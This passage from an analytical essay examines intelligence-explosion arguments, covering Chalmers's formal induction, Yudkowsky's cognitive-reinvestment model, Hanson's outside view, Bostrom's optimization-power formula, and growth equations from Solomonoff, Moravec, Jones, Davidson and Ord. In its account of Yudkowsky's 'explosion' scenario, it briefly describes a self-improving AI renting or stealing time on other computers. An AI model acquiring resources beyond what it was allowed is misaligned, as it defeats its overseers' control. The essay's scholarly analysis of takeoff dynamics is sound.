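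Almost nobody expects a teaching explosion, but the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. Even if teaching did improve this way for a while, the limits of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that machine designers, unlike teachers, can replace the "brain" they work on. That would remove one cause of diminishing returns, but there may be others, such as good ideas becoming harder to find.

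### The version without intelligence

So far the argument has relied on a single quantity called intelligence, which we can compare across people and machines of every kind. Many researchers doubt that such a quantity exists, so Chalmers offers a second version that replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to solve some kind of reasoning problem.

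He then gives a short formal analysis. A "parameter" is a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system, and it measures a capacity if systems with more of the capacity always have higher numbers. The other definitions are these:

- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates.
- G strictly tracks H if, whenever a has more G than b, the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
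- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H.
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x), and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from x, meaning every system at the end of a chain of creators that starts with x and has rising values of G.

Suppose that G is self-amplifying relative to us, and call us AI₀. Then we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ now stand for the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), say 1.1. Because G strictly tracks G′, we have G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀). We were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Together these give G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), so AI₁ can create a system with at least 1.1 times its own G. The same reasoning applies to that system and its successors, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Absent defeaters, G eventually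 passes every finite level, and so does H if G loosely tracks it.

The proof is correct and removes the need for a general measure of intelligence. But the definition of "self-amplifying" still contains the proportionality thesis. The first premise of this version is that G is a self-amplifying parameter, and the growth of G follows from that in a few lines. G is also a placeholder. Chalmers argues that it is "not unreasonable" to think that programming ability fits, but he doesn't provide a scale on which anyone could check the ratios.

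An exact measure of intelligence can still fail to meet the argument's conditions. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines one on which, under its assumptions, a machine apparently cannot design a more intelligent machine. If G is that measure, even the first condition, that G′(x) is greater than G(x), does not hold.

The second half of the argument, about H, is weaker than the first. Chalmers concludes that if G explodes, "H will explode with it", but loose tracking guarantees only that H eventually passes every level. In his example, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, which takes 73 generations if G grows 10 percent in each. If H instead rose by only one point each time G became ten times as large, it would take about 2,400 generations to go from 1 to 100. G loosely tracks H in both cases, but few would call the second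 an explosion of H.

There may also be no correlation at all. A machine could become a superhuman programmer without becoming any better at science or making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, in contrast to structural obstacles, which prevent G from amplifying itself. He names three of the structural kind. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit of what is possible, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish after the first few steps. He thinks the first is unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached a limit. He also thinks the second is unlikely, at least for abilities such as programming, and that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the three.

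He answers the correlation obstacle by arguing that the programmers only have to become able to create other systems with more H, even if their own H does not rise. In his example, better design ability probably doesn't make a machine happier, but it might enable the machine to design happy systems. Whether the machine would do so depends on its motives, so part of the correlation problem becomes a possible defeater.

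The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred and will distort what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would still capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would be enormously significant. He added that the argument may also work for a measure that humans did not devise.

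The reply shows why we would care about the conclusion if the argument were sound, but not that the argument is sound for a human-centred measure. An exam that covers everything humans value in a mathematician might have a top mark, and then no machine could score a hundred times as high as a human who already gets 80 percent. If we extended the exam upwards, we would still need a reason to believe that higher marks go with a proportionately greater ability to design better exam-takers. Chalmers warns that abilities which go together in humans may not do so in machines. As he complains, Dennett did not use his objection to deny any particular premise, but it bears on the proportionality thesis more than either of them made clear.

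### How long, and with what resources?

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the prediction but denied that it was interesting. In the abstract of *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he agrees that our civilization should have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but claims that this follows "simply by extrapolating historical trends". These trends include the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade, and economic and cultural development, which makes a society more capable even if its members stay the same.

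Chalmers replied that Hanson ignores the time frame. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence in humans but not a gap close to the one between a human and a mouse. Culture may be more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain of that size. Hanson expects faster growth to produce another such gain within centuries, but Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for the speedup.

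This seems right about the Flynn effect. But the reply relies on AI++ arriving quickly, and the induction leaves out how long each step takes. Chalmers acknowledges this and adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains. If the hundredfold rise takes 49 generations and has to fit into 30 years, each generation has about seven months to design, build and test its successor. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but not necessarily the construction of a chip factory. Ord finds that how explosive the growth can be depends crucially on how long each round of improvement takes.

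Chalmers has a fallback in case intelligence stops rising early. He says that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels above us, perhaps as far as a human is above a dog. This is plausible, but he does not count speed alone as intelligence, so the fallback supports a different conclusion from the one he set out to prove. That conclusion may be more useful in practice. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author argue that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

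Time also affects what a system "can create", a phrase on which both versions depend. With unlimited time, a dull designer could write out every program up to a certain length, test them all and keep the best. A brilliant designer could not find a better program within that length, so the two would have the same G′ despite their different levels of G, and the proportionality thesis would be false. If each has ten years and one data centre, the brilliant designer will probably do much better, and we could at least try to measure by how much. The answer might be different for one year or for a thousand data centres, and Chalmers does not specify how much time or computing power to assume.

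## How did Yudkowsky and Bostrom try to make the argument quantitative?

Chalmers asks how intelligent the next machine would be, but doesn't specify the resources available to build it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts with those resources. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, design faster processors or improve its own algorithms. Each of these lets it do more thinking, which it can use in the same way. Yudkowsky calls the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and thinks the problem belongs with economics because economists already study how agents invest resources to gain more resources.

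Economists also had equations for a general speedup of growth. But according to Yudkowsky, nobody had formally modelled smarter-than-human machines producing even smarter ones. He quotes a 2010 survey by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought this might be "the most important and hardest problem to crack".

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is roughly the ability to hit narrow targets in many subjects with little computing. He doubts that this definition corresponds to much in the historical record, so here he settles for "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains". He points out that people could ask why fire is hot long before they could define fire. This is a fair way to pose a question, but plotting a growth curve requires a numerical measure of intelligence.

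### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In their pile of uranium and graphite bricks, each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. Such a reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

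The doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late. The prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce a manageable experiment or a disaster, depending on how long each cycle takes. For machines, Ord shows that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

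Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work buy 3 units of improvement, adding those 3 units to the work raises the improvement to about 3.0013, and the next round adds almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. Growth speeds up gradually as AI systems do more of the work.
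- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycle is short. The AI rewrites its own code, or rents or steals time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He adds that he is not arguing by analogy, and the two cases are very different. Fermi understood uranium atoms and had instruments that counted neutrons, but nobody knows how to count the improvements that one improvement leads to. Fermi's k also stayed where he set it, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would change its own k. With a constant k and a constant cycle time, growth is only exponential, so faster growth depends on how k and the cycle time change.

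### Evidence from evolution and technology

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to estimate the returns. If each improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard to find as the last, he reasons, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the figures he uses, the later step took 1.8 million years and the earlier one 3.2 million. He admits that three named fossils prove little, because nobody has measured how much cognition improved in each interval. He turns instead to brain sizes, throat shapes and tools, which to him "sort of look linear" or slightly better.

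His argument about energy is more careful. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had been little use, evolution would have favoured the smaller brain and used the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more useful, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

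Yudkowsky also uses population genetics to argue that evolution would almost have stopped if improvements to the brain had become much less valuable as brains got better. A new mutation with a fitness advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations.

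Yudkowsky uses this to answer an objection to his own case. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so steady progress could hide diminishing returns to selection. The genetics limits how far those returns can have diminished. But the formula is about offspring, not problem-solving. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a slightly cleverer hominid might have had many more children because everyone preferred the cleverest mate. An AI working on its own code has no equivalent advantage. The evolutionary record is good evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, since our brains are four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could improve its own algorithms.

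Yudkowsky extrapolates from the evolution of brains to self-improving AI by "folding in" the curve of improvement. Natural selection improved brains from outside, under roughly constant pressure. A self-improving AI would use its current ability to improve itself, so its power to make further improvements would grow as it improved. He therefore expects such an AI either to get stuck at a low level or to take off, with few cases in between.

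This requires engineers to face a difficulty curve no harder than evolution's. He argues that theirs should be easier because they can plan. Evolution, for example, has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages are hard to evolve. The argument is plausible for wheels and for the levels of intelligence that evolution has already reached, but there is no evolutionary curve to compare with beyond the human level.

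The evidence from technology is mixed. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but its chips also improved exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the spending. In chess, exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in a program's rating. The number of scientific papers also grows exponentially, while Yudkowsky suspects that progress in many fields is roughly constant from year to year. He concludes that no single growth rule covers all these cases, and that it would be a mistake to pick one and apply it to AI. He wants a model of the underlying causes (economists call these "microfoundations") that would fit the chips, the chess programs and the hominids together.

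### Hanson's outside view

Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, distrusted this kind of model. In the posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson recommends an "outside view", comparing a future event with similar past ones instead of imagining how it would unfold. He counts perhaps four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he estimates that the next jump would take a few years at most and lead to a doubling time of a week to a month.

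The world economy currently doubles about every 15 years, so Hanson's forecast is gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. They disagree mainly about how widely the growth would be shared. In Hanson's scenario, software copies of human brains, or "ems", join the workforce, and the whole economy speeds up together. As Yudkowsky understands Hanson's reasoning, one AI is unlikely to matter much next to seven billion people, so AI research would depend for a long time on contributions from everywhere, though Yudkowsky notes that Hanson has not confirmed this summary. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull ahead of everyone else because its AI could reinvest its gains in itself.

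Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's model that copying human minds increases only their number. Someone with spare computing power could also run faster, larger or better-designed minds, and he thought any of these would achieve more than extra copies, since no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual work. Commenting on a draft, Hanson replied that modelers who leave out a factor don't necessarily think it negligible, and that they usually have to leave something out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought everything Hanson had left out would make growth faster, so Hanson's forecast was bound to be too low.

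They also disagreed about which quantities to trust. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already proved useful in familiar cases. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes what engineers with human brains have achieved, and there is little reason to expect the same pace from engineers who think a million times faster. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer is a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines.

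Yudkowsky is right that the outside view depends on what one compares AI with. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose computer chips, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Four past jumps are also too few to support a forecast as exact as "a week to a month". But Hanson's caution has some merit, because almost any curve is easy to defend without measured quantities, and nobody has measured Yudkowsky's k.

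### Three steps toward formality

Yudkowsky proposed three steps. First, each side would state its position as functions that relate investment to output, and specify which past observations it takes to rule out which functions. For example, the comparison of humans with chimpanzees should count against the view that intelligence requires exponentially larger brains. The second step was to put all the positions into a common format and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third and most ambitious step was to assign a probability to every function in a broad set, favouring simple and regular ones, and update these probabilities on the historical evidence.

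Yudkowsky expected even a successful third step to give only a handful of yes-or-no answers. He thought one would be that AI does "go FOOM", his phrase for a sudden explosion, but he did not claim to know a precise speed, such as "120,000 nanofooms per second". He expected early attempts to give answers more like "Dunno".

The third step is hard to apply consistently because a curve can look simple on one scale and not on another, as when sound is measured in decibels rather than watts. Two careful researchers could start with different ideas of what counts as a simple curve and get different answers from the same history.

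Yudkowsky defended his position in words over nearly fifty pages, but he did not carry out even the first step for it. In the last section of the study, he restated the task as the open problem of establishing what we think we know about the growth rates of cognitive reinvestment, and how we think we know it. He guessed that the whole project would take a PhD thesis or a funded team. He also candidly admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out an explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, which suggests that a formal result would not easily have changed his mind.

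### Optimization power and recalcitrance

A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put an actual equation into his book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

In Bostrom's formula, optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from the system itself, the project building it or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being made more intelligent by a given effort. Muehlhauser (2012) had used "optimization power" differently, to mean an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and defined intelligence as that ability divided by the resources the agent uses.

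Bostrom argues that recalcitrance might be low around the human level even if better algorithms are hard to find. The system's owners could buy more computers, and a system that reads quickly could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one participant asks why a machine would reach the human level without having read most of the internet on the way. Later language models have borne out this doubt, since they acquire their abilities by training on vast amounts of internet text.

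Bostrom expects the system to reach a "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, optimization power (the numerator) grows with intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance. In the simplest example of this, there is no outside help, intelligence starts at 1, optimization power equals intelligence, and all constants are 1 per year.

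| Recalcitrance | Rate of growth | Intelligence after t years | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 1 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Constant (R = 1) | I | eᵗ | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

In the first case, the work gets harder exactly as fast as the machine gets better at it, so progress is steady. In the second, growth is exponential. In the third, every gain both increases the effort and makes it more productive, and intelligence passes every finite level before the end of the first year.

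Bostrom works through the second case and a variant of the third. In the variant, people supply a constant effort c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, so recalcitrance must have been falling in proportion to 1/I. If that continues after the crossover, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom puts thousandfold growth at 17.9 months, but the equation gives 17.97. The curve is so steep by then that growth at 17.9 months is only about 260-fold. Bostrom doesn't think intelligence would really become infinite, and notes that physical limits would intervene.

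The weak point is the assumption that research effort was constant, because whether the model produces a singularity depends on how fast effort was growing. Bostrom chose the 18-month doubling time to match Moore's law and advances in software, but Intel's research effort was growing exponentially over the same period, as Yudkowsky had pointed out. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the model would give exponential growth without a blow-up. If effort had doubled every three years, recalcitrance would have fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of intelligence, and the blow-up in the table's simplified setup would come after two years instead of one.

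### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance in the formula, and argues that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence.

The lack of a scale for intelligence is a bigger problem than the lack of a unit. If we doubled all the intelligence scores, the constants would change, but the shape of the growth in each row of the table would not. Suppose instead that we measured the machine in the second row by how many times its intelligence had doubled. Its score would then rise by the same amount every year. Since its optimization power would still be growing exponentially, its recalcitrance would have to grow exponentially too, though it was constant on the original scale. The expression c + I also adds the programmers' effort to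 the machine's intelligence, which makes sense only if the two have a common unit.

Benthall begins his second complaint by wrongly stating that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom does, and claims that a fast takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as optimization power rose quickly enough. Benthall then assumes that recalcitrance increases linearly with intelligence, shows that growth eventually becomes linear, and concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion.

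The mathematics is right about the long run, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If recalcitrance is 1 + I/1000 and everything else is as in the table, growth eventually becomes linear, at about 1,000 points a year. Before that, however, the machine reaches a thousand times its original intelligence in 7.9 years, compared with 6.9 years if recalcitrance had stayed at 1. If recalcitrance equals I, the same rise takes 999 years. Both cases fit Benthall's description, so we would need to know how much harder improvement gets, and Benthall has no more data on this than Bostrom.

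He does try to get a firmer grip on recalcitrance by looking at one ability, prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better prior beliefs, but Benthall defines these as whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to change them.
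- It could collect better data, but this depends on its surroundings and not on the system alone.

Benthall infers that a system could not explode by rewriting its algorithms alone. This is a better argument than the equation because it identifies what might run out, but it doesn't show how soon. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at perfection, but we can infer little from that about a system that is far from perfect. Chess programs have gained a lot from better software. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on a desktop processor, about 500 points above IBM's purpose-built Deep Blue. Few advocates assume the AI must improve without new hardware or data, either. Benthall calls his own case "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

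### What the notation gained

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism, accusing Bostrom of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's study, replies that Bostrom's equations are a toy model meant only for illustration, and that he could have represented a system by a profile of many abilities. It adds that vague words are better than precise metrics that overstate our knowledge.

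MIRI defends vague quantities by imagining a Sumerian merchant who predicts, soon after the invention of writing, that it will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. The merchant can't measure this level but turns out to be broadly right. The example offers limited reassurance because we already know that this prediction came true. Other merchants could have made equally vague predictions about other inventions and been wrong.

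If the formula is a toy, it also gives little support to Bostrom's forecast that a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a medium one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The formula is compatible with all three. Bostrom's reasons for the forecast are the informal ones about buying computers, reading libraries and attracting investment. One member of the reading group found them too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, since many projects attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world.

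The notation still improved on Good's three sentences. Good moved directly from a better designer to a better machine, whereas the formula separates how much effort the designer can supply from how much improvement that effort produces. The claim that machines will do the research concerns only the first quantity, and the claim that research gets harder concerns only the second, so neither is enough to show whether an explosion would happen. The formula also includes time, which Chalmers's induction leaves out.

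But the formula doesn't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance separately. For any rising curve of intelligence and any record of effort, we can divide the effort by the growth rate and call the result recalcitrance, so no history could contradict the equation. To test it, we would have to estimate recalcitrance in one period and use that estimate to predict growth in the next. This is feasible for computer chips, where we can count both researchers and transistors, but for intelligence we would first need to find something to count.

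## What do growth equations show, and what do they assume?

The oldest equations for an improvement loop describe the computing power that a dollar buys, which engineers can measure. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as able as human computer scientists joining the people who were already making computers cheaper. The series of ever shorter doubling times that adds up to four years is Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, which also includes the human researchers and a limited budget.

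The model has two variables that both start at 1: c, the size of the research community (people and machines together), and x, the computing power per dollar.

- dc/dt = R × x. The community grows by the machines that a yearly budget R can buy.
- d(ln x)/dt = a × c. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a to 0.1733 a year, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years.

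Together they give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, a community twice the size grows about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity on a finite date for any budget above zero. At the starting prices, a budget of R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community every year, and Solomonoff calculates that c would become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget he gets 11.11 years, and with a hundredth he gets 21.51, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. Exact solutions of his equation give slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

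In the middle case, which Solomonoff works through as an example, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years later, at the usual rate of progress, they would cost $100 million, and if $10 million a year were spent from then on, the equation would reach infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high", but he considered a hundredfold growth of the community very likely. In his equation, though, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and it reaches a hundredfold only six weeks before the singularity, so the equation can support that forecast only if it stays accurate almost until it breaks down.

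He knew that the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper would probably fail first. Costs had kept falling because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and transistors with integrated circuits. His only basis for expecting further technologies that nobody had discovered yet was "a faith based on performance of the past".

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) examined how far he could weaken such assumptions and still get a singularity. He starts with the world's stock of knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V, and assumes that each unit of knowledge added multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = eᵂ. If people work at a steady pace, W grows at a constant rate and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, W grows at the rate V, and speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

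Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, because knowledge brings both faster computers and more of them, there is a singularity again, though he had expected none under these weaker assumptions.

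In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge never becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, explains that knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which by itself gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies the rate by the available computing resources, which grow exponentially on their own, so the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. Sandberg sees no reason why the resources should follow a fixed schedule, since a more knowledgeable society could presumably obtain more of them. His claim that any such feedback would produce a singularity is slightly too strong. If the resources rose with any positive power of knowledge, there would be a singularity, but if they rose only with its logarithm, growth would still be doubly exponential.

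### When a power law blows up

Most later models use a single equation, or something that reduces to it:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is whatever the self-improvement loop improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how the rate of improvement depends on A. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. Bostrom's formula becomes this equation when optimization power and recalcitrance are each proportional to a power of intelligence.

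We can find when A becomes infinite by adding up the doubling times. After each doubling, A must grow by twice as much to double again, but it grows 2ʳ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. For r = 2 this ratio is one half, so if the first doubling takes two years, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. For r = 1.1 the ratio is 0.93, and the total is still finite. For r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and for smaller r each takes longer than the last, so the total is infinite. A singularity therefore occurs exactly when r is above 1. If A starts at 1, it occurs at time 1/(k(r − 1)).

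In the following table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so growth begins at 10 percent a year in every row.

| r | After 9 years | After 19 years | After 99 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 35 | never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.7 | about 20,000 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 10²⁰ | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 400 | no value | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 | no value | no value | 10 years |

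After nine years, the rows for exponents 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 4 percent, which noisy measurements would easily hide, but only the 1.1 row leads to a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised by how little it takes to produce one. Any exponent above 1 is enough, though the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1.

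Economists mostly avoided exponents above 1. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper that considers a model of knowledge plausible only if knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. This leaves only exponential growth, since knowledge would start from zero at a finite date with an exponent below 1 and become infinite at one with an exponent above 1. Sandberg objects that this requires a rough model to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite values in places, and physicists use it everywhere else. Sandberg takes an infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model will become important before that point, and he would judge the model by how well it fits the past and present.

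Such a model fitted world population for a long time and then failed. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that population grows to whatever size technology can support, and that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Population then grows in proportion to its own square, so r is 2 and the model has a singularity. Kremer found that historical growth rates were roughly proportional to population. But Sandberg notes that population has not fitted a curve of this kind since 1970, and nobody could have predicted that from the curve.

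### AI as the research staff

The model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 would seem to rule out an explosion (the sign ^ marks an exponent):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. β is above 0 because later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. If the number of researchers stays constant, A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1 − β). This exponent is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

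Recent models of AI research keep this equation but change where the researchers come from. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it can do with a given amount of computing, and let C be the amount of computing. If AI systems do all the research, the labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the power law again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, which means that additional researchers speed progress more than increasing difficulty slows it. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Then r is 0.5 with a fixed human staff and 1.2 with AI researchers. If β is 0.8 instead, r is only 0.9 with AI researchers, and there is no explosion even though machines do all the work.

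Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution for computer hardware. Solomonoff's second equation is in effect Jones's with λ = 1 and β = 0, so it leaves out duplication and the growing difficulty of research. Solomonoff suspected that λ should be above 1 for machines. In an afterthought to his article, he argued that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could communicate far better than people can.

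Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the new version to software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. In Jones's model, if the research staff grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by about n × λ/β percent. If software improves faster than its research staff grows, that is evidence that λ is greater than β, and that replacing the staff with AI could start an explosion. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably does improve faster, and that dramatically better systems could follow within months even with fixed computing power. Their conclusion depends on the estimates of both rates. It also assumes that λ and β stay the same when AI replaces the researchers, which past data on human researchers cannot establish.

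Research in fields other than software might also contribute to explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, while higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A simpler model in Sandberg's survey shows how this can happen when neither loop is strong enough alone. Suppose that doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.6, and that doubling the equipment does the same. If both double, the rate rises by a factor of 2^1.2, which is enough for a singularity.

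In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years from full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", which here could be the remaining 95 percent. Suppose that a research project takes six months of programming followed by six months of experiments. Even with infinitely fast programmers, it would take six months. The simple power law leaves this out, since it treats research labour as one quantity that AI supplies in full. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion as long as tasks are automated fast enough, which in this example means that AI would have to speed up the experiments too.

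Economic growth could also rise sharply without recursive self-improvement. Trammell and Korinek find in their review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production work, including building more machines. Machines that do research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it by themselves. Hanson had earlier obtained economic doubling times of months in a model where machines replace workers and technology improves on a fixed schedule. That model has no improvement loop, and growth is fast because machines multiply faster than people.

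### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the power law, growth that is faster than exponential always produces a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of equation. He replaces kAʳ with any function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. As long as f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

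The function f(A) = A × log A lies between the exponential and singular cases. When A is 2ⁿ, its logarithm in base two is n, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to n. Starting from A = 2, successive doublings therefore take times roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of this series grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time, and it grows as a double exponential. If we square the logarithm, the times are roughly proportional to 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 1.64, so A becomes infinite in a finite time, as in the singular case.

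Moravec had found the same two cases in 2003. He then multiplied the growth rate by the logarithm of the logarithm, which gives a triple exponential, and kept multiplying by more deeply nested logarithms. Each new factor makes growth faster but still finite, while raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. He wondered what the limit of this sequence might be, a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

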